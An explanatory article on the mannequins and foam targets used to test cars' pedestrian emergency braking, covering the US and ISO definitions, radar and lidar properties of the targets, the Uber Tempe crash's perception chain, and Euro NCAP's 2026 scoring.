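# Mannequins, statues and pedestrian test dummies in vehicle perception

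## Why cars are tested on figures that are not people

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking (pedestrian AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision with a pedestrian and the driver has not braked, or has braked too weakly. Regulators and consumer-rating bodies test it on closed tracks by driving the car at a soft, human-shaped figure, usually mounted on a low moving platform, and recording whether the car stops in time. The figure, called the test target, imitates a person's outline, clothing and radar reflection, and the European version has limbs that move in a walking motion.

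A car passes a pedestrian test by braking for something that is not a pedestrian. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires most new light vehicles built from September 2029 to brake automatically when a collision with "a pedestrian" is imminent. To pass the test, the car must not collide with "the pedestrian test mannequin". The standard defines the mannequin, and even the steel road plate used in a different trial, but it does not define "pedestrian". A car whose detector responded to every living human being and to nothing else would hit the mannequin and fail. A much cruder detector that responded to any upright thing with two legs would have a fair chance of passing.

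Existing pedestrian detectors are imperfect, and they respond to a test mannequin because it resembles a person. For the same reason, they can respond to the shop mannequins, statues and scarecrows that cars pass on ordinary roads.

The first of these tests dates to 2016, according to *AEB Pedestrian*, a page from Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars their star ratings. Engineers had been preparing for some time. At a workshop in July 2012, described in *Evaluation of Pedestrian Targets for Use in Autonomous Emergency Brake System Testing* (Lemmen, Stoll and colleagues, 2013), test engineers ran 16 vehicles against 12 candidate figures and rated each figure's likeness to a human from 1 (very comparable) to 4 (not comparable). *Auto industry develops articulated pedestrian dummy* (Thornton, 2016) reported that the European carmakers' and suppliers' associations had joined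 with makers of test equipment to develop a more realistic figure with moving limbs. The American rule followed in 2024.

### From sensor signal to brakes

A car's sensors differ in how much they capture about a person. A camera records shape, posture and clothing but cannot measure speed directly. Radar measures distance and relative speed. In the systems that Lemmen and colleagues surveyed, radar detection depended mainly on how strongly the body reflected radio waves, while shape and posture hardly mattered. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. The software uses these signals to detect an object, give it a class label such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", track it from one moment to the next and predict where it will go. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the car brakes or steers away. Some designs merge several of these steps.

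A fatal crash led to an unusually full public account of such a chain. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the system's data. The software is now old, and it did all of the driving, whereas pedestrian AEB acts only in an emergency, but the steps in the chain are much the same.

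Uber's system labeled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and used the label to predict where the object was heading. It assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no fixed goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from the person's measured velocity if the label stayed "pedestrian" from one observation to the next. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and started over.

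The woman's labels changed repeatedly:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
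| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was nearly 110 metres away when radar first detected her, and it needed only about 40 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits. But without a stable label, the software had no track of her movement to extrapolate, so it did not predict that she would walk into the lane until she was already in it.

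The braking step then made things worse. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, braking within the permitted limits could not prevent the impact, and the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce its severity. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can only make a crash less severe.

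In production cars, the label can affect braking for a different reason. The Code of Federal Regulations requires automatic braking for a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 145 km/h, but for a pedestrian only up to 73 km/h. At 100 km/h, a manufacturer must therefore provide braking for an object labelled as a vehicle, but not for one labelled as a pedestrian. Recognition also takes time. Three of the four instrumented cars in Lemmen and colleagues' report needed up to half a second to detect a pedestrian and roughly another half second to reach full braking. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in one second.

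### Missed detections and false activations

A missed detection is a failure to recognise a real pedestrian. In the Tempe crash, the system failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian even though its sensors had registered her for more than five seconds. A false activation is emergency braking without a collision threat, which can startle the driver or leave a following car too little room to stop. Engineers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Software that brakes on weaker evidence will miss fewer people but brake unnecessarily more often. With its one-second pause, Uber accepted a higher risk of missed detections to reduce false activations.

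When the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed that cars must not touch the mannequin at all, carmakers argued that the requirement would make systems brake too early. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that it did not expect false activations from "well-designed systems", and that excessive ones might count as a safety defect. Its two tests for false activation provide rather weak evidence for that expectation. In one the car drives over a steel plate, in the other it passes between two stationary vehicles, and NHTSA calls the pair "by no means comprehensive". A car fails if it ignores the mannequin, but it is not penalised if it would also brake for statues, because neither false-activation test includes a human-shaped object.

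Whether a car should brake for a statue depends on where the statue is. Emergency braking for a statue on a plinth beside the road is a false activation, but braking for one that has fallen into the lane is correct, however the software classifies it.

These errors can all occur without a broken part. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. The international standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers emergency braking. It uses "functional insufficiency" for a limit of a system's specification or performance that can cause harm even though nothing has broken, and "triggering condition" for the circumstance on the road that turns this limit into hazardous behaviour. For example, a detector that cannot tell a bronze figure from a person has a functional insufficiency, and a bronze figure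 at the kerb may be the triggering condition.

### The test target is not a crash-test dummy

Engineers call both objects dummies, but the familiar crash-test dummy, here called an injury dummy, is a measuring instrument. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) proposes a new one, modelled on a man of roughly average height and weight. It sits inside the car during a frontal crash while its sensors record the forces on its body, and engineers use those readings to estimate how badly a person would have been hurt. The existing American frontal-crash rule uses this method. It sets a limit of 700 on a head-injury score, and a higher score is an apparent violation.

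A test target has to look like a person to cameras, radar and lidar, but it doesn't have to measure injuries. SAE International, an engineering-standards organisation, describes the aim in its *Active Safety Pedestrian Test Mannequin Recommendation* (2023) as figures "representative of real pedestrians to the sensors". The target also has to be harmless to the car, since even a light knock can shift a sensor and spoil every later run. Lemmen and colleagues suggested making it from soft foam, with no part heavier than 5 kg.

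To judge how badly a car's front end would injure a pedestrian, testers use a separate set of devices that represent individual body parts, launching them at the car one at a time. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopts four of these devices, including adult and child headforms. Euro NCAP combines the impact tests in a single rating with tests of pedestrian AEB, which use a foam figure, and rewards AEB only in cars whose front ends do well enough in the impact tests.

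Testers cannot use living people as targets, because many of the cars would hit them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that it had rated 194 pedestrian AEB systems from model year 2023 in daylight, partly from manufacturers' own data. Of these, 33 avoided the mannequin in every test condition. At night, 12 out of 114 did. Testers could safely use volunteers only with cars already certain to stop, which are the cars that least need testing. A person also does not cross a road in exactly the same way every time, and NHTSA typically ran each combination of scenario, speed and lighting five times per car. Volunteers did help to design the target by standing on a laboratory turntable 3.4 metres from a set of radar antennas, with no car involved.

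### Three meanings of "pedestrian"

In law, a pedestrian is a human being. California's Vehicle Code, for example, defines a pedestrian as "a person who is afoot" and extends the term to people using wheelchairs and some other devices. The definition does not depend on appearance, so it covers a person in a bear costume but not a waxwork.

A detector cannot apply that definition, because no sensor on a car measures personhood. Engineers train the software, in the words of Lemmen and colleagues, on "the visual appearance of real objects", and it learns something like a range of appearances, which includes outline, posture, contrast with the background and, in more advanced systems, the swing of the legs. It classifies whatever falls inside that range as a pedestrian. Statues may or may not fall inside it, depending partly on how people labelled them in the training images.

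The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2024) describes the adult mannequin as a device "with the appearance and radar cross section that simulates an adult pedestrian". Radar cross section measures how strongly an object reflects radar. To pass the test, a car has to recognise this mannequin.

The differences between the legal, software and test definitions of a pedestrian usually don't show. A person walking across a street is a pedestrian in law, is labeled as one if the detector works, and looks enough like the test mannequin for a test result to carry over. A bronze statue beside a crossing is not legally a pedestrian, but a camera-based detector that relies on outline and posture may well label it as one. The American test includes no statues, so this error would not affect the result. The test mannequin is not legally a pedestrian either, but the detector has to respond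 as if it were, so software that could distinguish mannequins from people and braked only for people would fail. The woman in Tempe was on foot and so a pedestrian in the ordinary legal sense, but Uber's software never labeled her as one. She was pushing a bicycle. The two American mannequins, an adult and a child, do not push bicycles, so passing the test would have been little evidence of how the software would respond to her.

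There is some reason to think the test's meaning of "pedestrian" matters most in practice. NHTSA remarks, from its experience with consumer ratings, that manufacturers design systems to meet whatever thresholds a programme sets. The American rule still requires a working system that brakes for actual pedestrians, including outside the tested scenarios. But the NTSB, which investigates accidents, warned in its comments on the draft that without a dedicated test or an explicit statement of what the system must do, any ability beyond the tested ones would remain "only presumed".

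## How a pedestrian test target is built and checked against people

A car passes the test by recognising one particular figure, so it matters who chose the figure's properties and what they compared it with. In 2013 Lemmen and colleagues, engineers from carmakers, suppliers, test houses and research institutes, proposed properties that would make a foam figure register on a car's sensors much as a person does. In 2018 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued a standard for these figures, ISO 19206-2, *Requirements for pedestrian targets*. According to a standards database at NIST, the US measurement institute, NHTSA incorporated the standard into the American braking rule in 2024, which gives it legal weight in the United States. ISO registered a revision in October 2024, but makers still build their figures to the 2018 text.

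Two data sheets, 4activeSystems' *4activePA* and Messring's *Euro NCAP Pedestrian Targets* (2024), describe figures sold for Euro NCAP's tests. The adult figures weigh less than 7 kg, and a car can hit them at up to 60 km/h. The table below compares these products with the 2013 proposals and the ISO standard. ISO uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation, and it only recommends several properties that one might expect it to require.

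| Property | Sensors it mainly serves | 2013 proposal | ISO 19206-2 | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | Cameras, lidar, radar | Adult 1800 mm, child 1200 mm | Average man; child of six or seven | Adult 1800 or 1820 mm; child 1154 or 1120 mm |
| Posture | Cameras, lidar | Adult walking, child running | Required: adult leans about 5°, child about 12° | As in the standard |
| Leg motion | Radar, advanced cameras | Left for later | Optional, but must be realistic if present | Included; moving arms and head cost extra from one maker |
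| Clothing | Cameras | Long sleeves and trousers in different colours | Black T-shirt and blue jeans recommended | Other colours available |
| Near-infrared reflectivity | Lidar | 40–60% for skin and clothes | Required, with details in an annex | Included |
| Radar reflection | Radar | −4.5 dBsm near 24 GHz, −5.5 dBsm near 77 GHz | Should be comparable to a person of the same size | Included |
| Skin temperature | Thermal cameras | 32 °C, give or take 2 °C | Optional | Heated version available |

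### Height, posture and clothing

Lemmen and colleagues based their adult dummy on an average man "without further justification", such as data from accident surveys. Of the European projects behind the proposal, one took its body measurements from an engineering handbook, another took them from a digital body model, and a third had used off-the-shelf mannequins. Lemmen and colleagues expected sensors to tolerate small differences between dummies. Messring's adult dummy is 20 mm taller than 4activeSystems' and 25 mm broader at the shoulders, and its child dummy is 34 mm shorter.

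ISO kept a figure the size of an average man and defines no separate male and female figures, on the ground that systems "should not rely on the sex of the pedestrian". That requirement is sensible, but it doesn't address size, and most women are shorter than the average man. *Radar Cross Section Measurements of Pedestrian Dummies and Humans* (2013), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that height has a significant effect on the radar echo, particularly around 77 GHz, one of the two frequency bands that car radars use. A pass with a figure of average male height is therefore rather weak evidence that radar would detect a much shorter adult equally well.

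Lemmen and colleagues posed the target in mid-stride, with the legs apart, the body leaning slightly forward and the face turned in the direction of travel. Posture matters most for cameras, because some detectors of the time recognised pedestrians from their outline alone. Others might also check that a person's centre of gravity lay between the feet, so they could fail to recognise a figure that swayed when its sled accelerated. ISO therefore requires the static adult target's centre of mass to lie between its feet.

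The equipment that holds the figure up can also keep sensors from recognizing it as a person. Lemmen and colleagues warned that a camera might detect the rod or ropes of an overhead rig and classify the figure and rig together as something other than a human. A gap under the shoes causes a similar problem. The groups behind the 2013 proposal wanted at most 7 or 15 mm between the feet and the road, whereas ISO recommends no more than 25 mm. ISO also asks for a carrier that blends into the road surface, with radar-absorbing material or a similar measure where the figure is mounted.

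The clothes have to stand out from the background and hang loosely without fluttering. The suggested outfit in 2013 was blue jeans with a light shirt, but by 2018 the shirt was black, which is closer to what people wear. In *Infrared Reflectivity of Pedestrian Mannequin for Autonomous Emergency Braking Testing* (2016), Haran and Chien drew on a study that had recorded pedestrians from 110 cars in everyday traffic. The representative colours for adults were black above the waist and very dark blue below it, and children's were similar. One outfit cannot represent everyone, and researchers have since tested detectors on the figure in other clothes.

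### Near infrared and heat

Lidar uses pulses of near-infrared laser light, just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. The target has to reflect these pulses about as well as a person does. Haran and Chien collected published measurements of white, black and Asian skin and found that all reflected about 40 to 60% of the light at the relevant wavelengths. Skin colour therefore makes little difference to lidar, although it makes a large difference to an ordinary camera. Their recommended range for the figure's skin matches the one in the 2013 proposal.

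Clothing varies much more. Haran and Chien measured 98 samples of cotton and polyester in a laboratory, at wavelengths from visible light well into the near infrared. Manufacturers choose dyes for their visible colour, and fabrics of the same colour can reflect laser light quite differently. One black cotton T-shirt fabric reflected 67% of the near-infrared light, while another black cotton reflected 4%. Most samples reflected roughly 41 to 75%. A figure dressed according to the 2013 proposal, in clothes that reflect 40 to 60%, resembles a common sort of pedestrian, but someone wearing the less reflective black cotton would return no more than a tenth as much laser light from the same area of cloth.

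Thermal cameras detect the heat that a body gives off in the far infrared. Lemmen and colleagues called for the figure's skin to be at 32 °C before every run and its supports to be within 5 °C of the surrounding air, so that the camera could tell them apart from the figure. ISO made all of this optional and noted that the targets in common use had no human-like heat signature. SAE International's recommendation also leaves out heat, covering only cameras, lidar and radar. 4activeSystems sells a heated figure, and the American rulemaking included a dispute over whether the official figure should be warm.

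### How strongly a person reflects radar

An object's radar cross section (RCS) is roughly the cross-sectional area of a metal sphere that would return an equally strong echo. Engineers usually convert the area to decibels relative to one square metre:

RCS in dBsm = 10 × log₁₀(RCS in m²)

Dividing a dBsm value by ten and raising ten to the result gives the radar cross-section in square metres. The proposed value for the adult target near 77 GHz is −5.5 dBsm, which is 10 to the power −0.55, or about 0.28 square metres. The value near 24 GHz is −4.5 dBsm, or about 0.35 square metres. A drop of 10 dB cuts the reflection to a tenth, and a drop of 3 dB cuts it to about half.

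An object's physical size is a poor predictor of its radar cross-section (RCS). *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation* (Rossman, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a study for NHTSA, used two metal corner reflectors to calibrate its radars. One measures 50 mm and has an RCS of −3.6 dBsm, or 0.43 square metres, which is more than the whole pedestrian target is supposed to have. A smaller reflector of this kind hidden in a foam figure's chest could give the figure the right total RCS, but the echo would come from a single point, whereas a person reflects from the entire body.

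Lemmen and colleagues looked for a human radar cross-section to copy, but published averages ranged from −8 to +4.8 dBsm (0.16 to 3 square metres). Some results contradicted each other, and some studies had measured too few people. A European research project therefore made its own measurements in August 2012 at the Joint Research Centre's radar laboratory in Ispra, Italy. Two volunteers stood on a turntable, and engineers recorded the echo in both radar bands at every 5 degrees of a full turn. Each volunteer did this in thin cotton clothes, a thin raincoat and a thick raincoat.

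These are the averages over the full turn for the band from 76 to 81 GHz, in dBsm:

| Outfit | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | −6.1 | −6.9 |
| Thin raincoat | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Thick raincoat | −3.5 | −4.8 |

The proposed −5.5 dBsm is the plain average of these six numbers. Four of the six come from people in raincoats, so the average gives more weight to wet-weather clothing than to cotton. The two cotton values average −6.5 dBsm, or 0.22 square metres, so a target built to the proposal reflects about a quarter more than the volunteers did in ordinary clothes.

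That gap is small compared with the variation within a single person. As one volunteer turned, the echo varied by roughly 10 dB, a factor of ten, and seemed somewhat stronger from the front and back, so a single average describes it only crudely. Two volunteers also hardly make up for the shortage of subjects that Lemmen and colleagues had found in the older studies. They left the permitted deviation open, and they gave no value for the child because nobody in the project had yet measured children.

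The same sessions helped settle how the reflection should be spread over the body. The engineers compared two foam figures with a person. One had small pieces of aluminium tape in a few places, and its echo fluctuated more as it turned, which could make a radar lose it while it was moving. The other wore a suit of fabric and aluminium, and its echo came from across the body in a pattern much like the human one. Lemmen and colleagues concluded that the whole surface should reflect. A figure like this also stays visible when a narrow beam hits only part of it.

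ISO has laboratories set their own limits rather than use the fixed averages of 2013. For each radar frequency, a laboratory measures people or standard reflectors, uses the results to set upper and lower limits for the target's echo, and checks that the echo stays within them. ISO requires these measurements but only recommends that the target resemble a person.

### Why the legs have to move

A radar measures speed through the Doppler effect. When an object approaches, the returning wave has a slightly higher frequency than the transmitted one, and the shift is

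f = 2v/λ

where v is the object's speed along the line to the radar and λ is the wavelength. The factor of two appears because the motion shortens both the outward and the return path. At 77 GHz the wavelength is about 3.9 mm. A torso moving straight towards a stationary radar at 1.4 m/s, a normal walking speed, shifts the signal by 2 × 1.4 / 0.0039, or about 720 Hz.

The other parts of the body move at different speeds from the torso. A foot on the ground is still and produces no shift, but it then has to catch up with the body. If it rests for half of each stride, it must average 2.8 m/s during the other half, which gives a shift of about 1,440 Hz. The shifts from the shins, knees and arms fall in between, and the whole pattern changes in rhythm with the step. This spread of frequencies around the torso's main shift is the micro-Doppler effect.

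The head, hands and feet of a rigid figure on a sled all move at the sled's speed, so the radar receives practically one frequency from them rather than a spread, even if the figure's shape and total reflection match a person's. To a radar that uses the rhythm of walking to identify pedestrians, the figure therefore resembles any other rigid moving object.

The effect is harder to see when someone crosses the road, because only motion along the radar's line of sight counts. For a pedestrian 10 metres ahead and 2 metres to one side, that is about a fifth of the walking speed. The torso's shift falls to about 140 Hz and the spread from the legs shrinks in the same proportion. (The car's own approach adds a much larger shift, but it is nearly the same for everything ahead.)

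In 2013 Lemmen and colleagues expected the first tests to use figures without moving limbs, because repeatable leg motion was technically difficult and only future systems were likely to need it. ISO still permits static targets, but if the legs move, their micro-Doppler spread "shall be comparable to that of a real pedestrian". The figure must also not appear to float or walk in place, so its leg motion has to match the sled's speed. Messring's adult figure has settings for 3, 5 and 8 km/h.

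The targets' motion remains simple. *A Generalised Approach to Active Pedestrian Safety Testing* (Doric, 2017) reports that the Euro NCAP figures of that time had one electric motor for each hip, lower legs that swung passively, and arms that stayed still. Doric thought this adequate for standardised tests but not for developing new systems, some of which try to predict a pedestrian's path from gaze direction or chest tilt. He also cited research in which only 35% of pedestrians crossed the street in a straight line. His own figure had artificial muscles driven by compressed air and could replay recorded human movements.

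A commercial figure with more joints followed in 2023. *AB Dynamics launches next-generation pedestrian ADAS target* (Brook-Jones, 2023; ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems) describes how it can move at the knees, hips, shoulders and neck. Motors drive the knees separately from the hips, so the foot can stay in place on the ground during the stance phase, when it carries the body's weight. AB Dynamics calls the usual fault, in which the supporting foot slides along, "Flintstoning". Joseph Kelly, chief engineer at the sister company that helped to develop the figure, said that a correct stance phase "can be a critical factor" in whether a braking system classifies the target as a pedestrian.

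The claim is plausible, because a resting foot contributes the zero-speed part of a walking person's radar signature, and a camera system that tracks gait might also detect a sliding foot. But Kelly's company has an interest in the claim being true, and the announcement doesn't measure how often cars misclassify a figure whose feet slide. If he is right, a car could miss the simpler figure in a test and still recognise a person walking normally. The official tests make little use of the extra joints, and users can replace the moving arms and head with static ones for Euro NCAP tests.

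### Did the detectors choose their own test?

The July 2012 workshop at the German Federal Highway Research Institute was meant to show which of the available figures worked and whether the proposed properties were right. The seven adult and five child figures all wore identical jeans and shirts so that clothing would not affect the comparison. Of the 16 vehicles, twelve used cameras, seven used radar (some used both), and one had a thermal camera. The engineers based their marks, from 1 (best) to 4, on the sensor readings and on whether the system triggered.

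Figures close to the proposed properties did best. Posture particularly influenced the results, and upright figures with their legs apart scored well. The child figures tended to do worse than the adult ones. The backgrounds were not well controlled, and this alone seemed to make cars sometimes recognise the same figure early or late. Lemmen and colleagues nevertheless became more confident in their specification.

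This procedure is circular. The marks were supposed to measure likeness to a human, but the engineers based them on how existing detectors reacted, and Lemmen and colleagues describe no parallel runs with real people. Figures of the kind that did well were then used to judge detectors. If all 16 cars had relied on outline alone, a figure with the right outline would have earned a 1 even if it differed from a person in every other respect, because no car in the workshop could have detected the difference.

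The marks for the child figures could mean that the figures were poor copies of children, or that they were good copies and the detectors were bad at recognising children. If the figures were poor copies, the makers should change them until cars recognise them, but if the detectors were at fault, doing so would hide a dangerous weakness in the cars. To find out which it was, the engineers would have needed to know how the same detectors responded to real children.

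The circularity is only partial, because the radar values came from measuring the two volunteers on the turntable, without using a pedestrian detector. The measurement took place a month after the workshop, so the engineers could not have adjusted the test figures to match it beforehand. The Joint Research Centre reported that the figures' average reflection was slightly lower than that of people. Haran and Chien's skin and fabric values are also independent of detectors. A figure that matches such measurements resembles people in those respects, regardless of how a car's detector classifies it.

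Later comparisons are less reassuring. In *Investigation of the Radar Cross-Section and its Optimization Potential for ADAS Tests*, Magai, Molnar and colleagues (2025) used a car-mounted radar on a Hungarian test track to compare a foam adult of their own design with five people, taking readings at every metre from 5 to 30 metres. Up to 15 metres, the figure's reflection was fairly close to the average person's. Farther away, it was often stronger. A radar may therefore detect the figure sooner than it would a person, which would overstate the car's performance.

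Across all distances, the correlation between the figure's values and the human average was 0.52, which Magai and colleagues call moderately strong. But correlation is the wrong measure of how closely the figure matches a person, because it shows only whether two sets of values rise and fall together. A figure that reflected ten times too strongly at every distance could still have a perfect correlation. The gaps at each distance are more informative. The figure was not a certified product. Magai and colleagues also measured it together with its platform, so the excess may not have come from the foam body.

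Rossman and colleagues tested new, certified adult and child dummies from 4activeSystems. A robotic cart with two commercial car radars approached each dummy from 40 metres to 4 metres, from the front, the back and both sides. They ran ten sessions with the radars at one height and ten more at three heights, taking the dummies apart between sessions. ISO 19206-2 gives no formula for its limits, so the team had to redraw them from an example graph in the standard. The standard also does not specify how much of the measured curve must lie within the limits.

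The adult figure gave consistent results from the side, with at least 84% of its curve within the limits in every session, and usually all of it. When it faced the radar, the share ranged from 7 to 100% in the sessions at one height and from 35 to 100% in the others. The child figure's results varied from every direction. Readings from the metal calibration reflectors hardly changed over the same period, so Rossman and colleagues attributed the variation to the figures. Reassembly may have contributed, since small changes in the position of the parts could alter the echo.

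These results show that one figure can present a noticeably different radar target from one day to the next, at least from the front. The effect on crossing tests is probably small, because the car's radar faces the figure's side. It is more of a concern in tests where the figure walks along the road with its front or back to the car. The percentages do not measure how far the figure departs from a person. The example limits belong to one unnamed radar, and ISO intends laboratories to work out their own for each sensor.

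ISO's procedure can avoid this circularity only if someone measures enough people, and the samples have been small. In China, Liu, Ma and colleagues set their radar and infrared limits for the 4activeSystems adult dummy by measuring one person of similar build (*Research on Calibration Technology of AEB Target Pedestrian Dummy*, 2021). Such limits can show that the dummy resembles that person, but not how much pedestrians differ from one another.

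Better samples would not remove the circularity entirely, because detectors also influenced which properties people thought to measure. Lemmen and colleagues collected their list of properties from carmakers, their suppliers and test houses. ISO mainly covers sensors in common use, and a figure intended for particular sensors only has to meet the requirements for those sensors. This rule keeps the figures affordable, but it allows a target to comply fully while lacking something every living person has, such as body heat, as long as the sensors on the cars under test do not detect it.

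### Infants and toddlers

Until August 2025, the smallest standard target represented a child of six or seven. That month, ISO/TS 19206-9, *Requirements for small child targets* (ISO, 2025), added an infant of 9 to 12 months, 729 mm tall, and a two-year-old, 847 mm tall. The dimensions are averages for boys and girls together, from American data that the drafters checked against two other sources. Neither this document nor the 2018 standard describes a child of three, four or five.

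The new infant and toddler figures are mainly for parking and other manoeuvres at up to 30 km/h, and they normally stay still. Their joints bend so testers can pose them. Both must be able to stand and sit. The infant must also hold a crawling pose, and the toddler a walking pose. When crawling, the infant is only 342 mm high and 587 mm long, a very different outline from the upright, legs-apart figure that did well in 2012.

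At these speeds cars rely largely on cameras and on ultrasonic parking sensors, which emit sound pulses and time the echo. ISO requires each figure's ultrasonic echo to be between 50 and 150% of the echo from a standard pole. Clothes can absorb or reflect sound unpredictably, so ISO recommends leaving the figure undressed for official tests with these sensors. If a test involves a collision and the car also uses radar or lidar, ISO recommends dressing the figure in a T-shirt and trousers.

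For radar, ISO advises laboratories to measure older children instead of infants or toddlers and scale the results down. The radar limits for the two smallest targets can therefore be based entirely on measurements of older children. ISO treats the infant and the toddler as having the same radar cross section because they are so close in size.

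## What the braking tests demand, and what they leave out

A test with the same foam figure can be easy or hard, depending on how fast the car approaches, where the figure walks and how much light there is. Test organisations set these conditions in protocols, which determines which pedestrians a car has to recognise. The most detailed protocol is Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), which has applied since January 2026. Its current version dates from July.

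### One run from start to score

In one Euro NCAP scenario, an adult figure walks into the road from the near side in daylight while a car approaches at up to 60 km/h. Before testing begins, the manufacturer predicts how the car will perform at every combination of car speed and planned impact point. Euro NCAP then draws three combinations at random from the main part of this grid, excluding any for which the manufacturer predicted failure, and a laboratory tests them on the track.

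The track must be dry, nearly level and clear of other objects. The laboratory does not test in rain, in wind above 10 m/s or in less than 2,000 lux of daylight. A steering robot keeps the car within 5 cm of its line. The figure starts 4 metres from the car's centreline, speeds up over the first metre and walks the other three at 5 km/h. The laboratory times the car and the figure so that, without braking, the middle of the car's front would reach the figure's hip. In other runs, the laboratory moves the planned impact towards one side of the car. When the figure comes from the near side, an impact towards that side is harder to avoid because the figure has only just entered the car's path.

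The figure takes about 2.2 seconds to cover its last three metres, and in that time the car travels 36 metres. Stopping from 60 km/h under full braking takes roughly 16 metres on a surface with the minimum grip that Euro NCAP accepts. That leaves about 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the car to recognise the figure, decide to brake and build up brake pressure. Most of the cars that Lemmen and colleagues instrumented a decade earlier needed up to a second for this, so they would have had little time to spare.

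The run ends when the car stops, touches the figure or no longer has the figure in its path. If they touch, the laboratory takes the car's speed at the moment its front meets an imaginary box around the figure. At an approach speed of 60 km/h, the result earns credit as follows:

| Speed at impact | Colour | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Green | 1.00 |
| Up to 10 km/h | Yellow | 0.75 |
| Above 10 and up to 20 km/h | Orange | 0.50 |
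| Above 20 and up to 30 km/h | Brown | 0.25 |
| Above 30 km/h | Red | 0 |

A car that hits the figure at 25 km/h therefore still earns a quarter of the credit. For the main part of this scenario, the car's score is 0.5 points multiplied by the average credit the manufacturer predicts. Suppose the manufacturer predicts green at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 km/h and orange at 60 km/h, whatever the impact point. The average credit is 5.5 divided by 6, or 0.92, and the car earns 0.46 points.

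The laboratory's three runs can only confirm or lower this score. If all three match the predictions to within 2 km/h, the car keeps its 0.46 points. If two match, it keeps 67%, about 0.31. If only one matches, the car keeps a third if the manufacturer backed its predictions with approved simulations, and nothing if it only stated them. After a failed run, the manufacturer can pay for two more, and the car has to pass both.

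The pedestrian scenarios together are worth 10 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. A car scores nothing in this part of the rating unless its pedestrian AEB works from 10 km/h, by day and by night.

### How the tests grew

In 2016 Euro NCAP tested only daylight crossings, with adults walking or running into the road and a child emerging from behind parked cars. In 2018 it added night tests and scenarios in which the figure walks along the road. ANCAP, the sister programme in Australia and New Zealand, adapts Euro NCAP's protocols. By 2019 its version covered cars reversing towards a pedestrian, and a version published in 2021 for use from 2023 added more pedestrian scenarios. The 2026 protocol also has the figure cross the path of a turning car.

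*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues, explains that a car could do very well at the tested speeds and positions and noticeably worse when these changed a little. This problem worried the organisers most, and adding more scenarios did not solve it, so they split the score for each scenario into parts. About 80% of the points go to the "standard range", the basic grid of speeds and impact points. Another 10% go to the "extended range", which contains harder cases such as higher speeds or impacts near the edge of the car. The last 10% go to "robustness layers", which each change one condition of a standard run.

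Some layers change how the figure or the driver behaves, and the laboratory checks these on the track. For the adult walking in from the near side, it may raise the figure's speed from 5 to 8 km/h or lower it to 3, turn its path by up to 20 degrees, or start it a quarter closer to the impact point. At 60 km/h, starting closer cuts the time left for recognition and brake build-up from about 1.2 seconds to about half a second. Euro NCAP allows for this by accepting any result better than red.

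In another layer, a human driver takes over from the robots shortly before the critical moment and may look at a phone to avoid reacting to the figure. The laboratory applies only one such layer, chosen at random, in each scenario.

Other layers make the figure harder to perceive by adding rain, low sun, dazzling headlamps or roadside objects. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the roadside objects, including rubbish bins, parked bicycles, bollards and a lamp post 23 cm thick. The laboratory uses these layouts only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks for them. Otherwise the programme relies on the manufacturer's evidence.

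Leaving out minor scene details is a weakness, because they can affect braking considerably. In exploratory trials, Palao and colleagues found that some systems with high scores in the plain scenarios braked much less effectively after a small change, such as adding traffic cones along the car's path. The trials covered only four cars and reported the effects in broad bands, so they can't establish how common the problem is, but they do show that a good result on an empty track doesn't guarantee one on a cluttered street.

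### The figure's appearance hardly counts

The "appearance" robustness layer covers the same kind of road user with a different look, such as a different colour, shape or accessories. It applies to every pedestrian scenario, but Euro NCAP runs no track test for it, and the laboratory never changes the figure's clothes, even on request. The "type" layer, which covers a different kind of road user within the same group, has no track test either. The protocol gives an electric standing scooter as an example of a different type of bicycle but gives no example for pedestrians.

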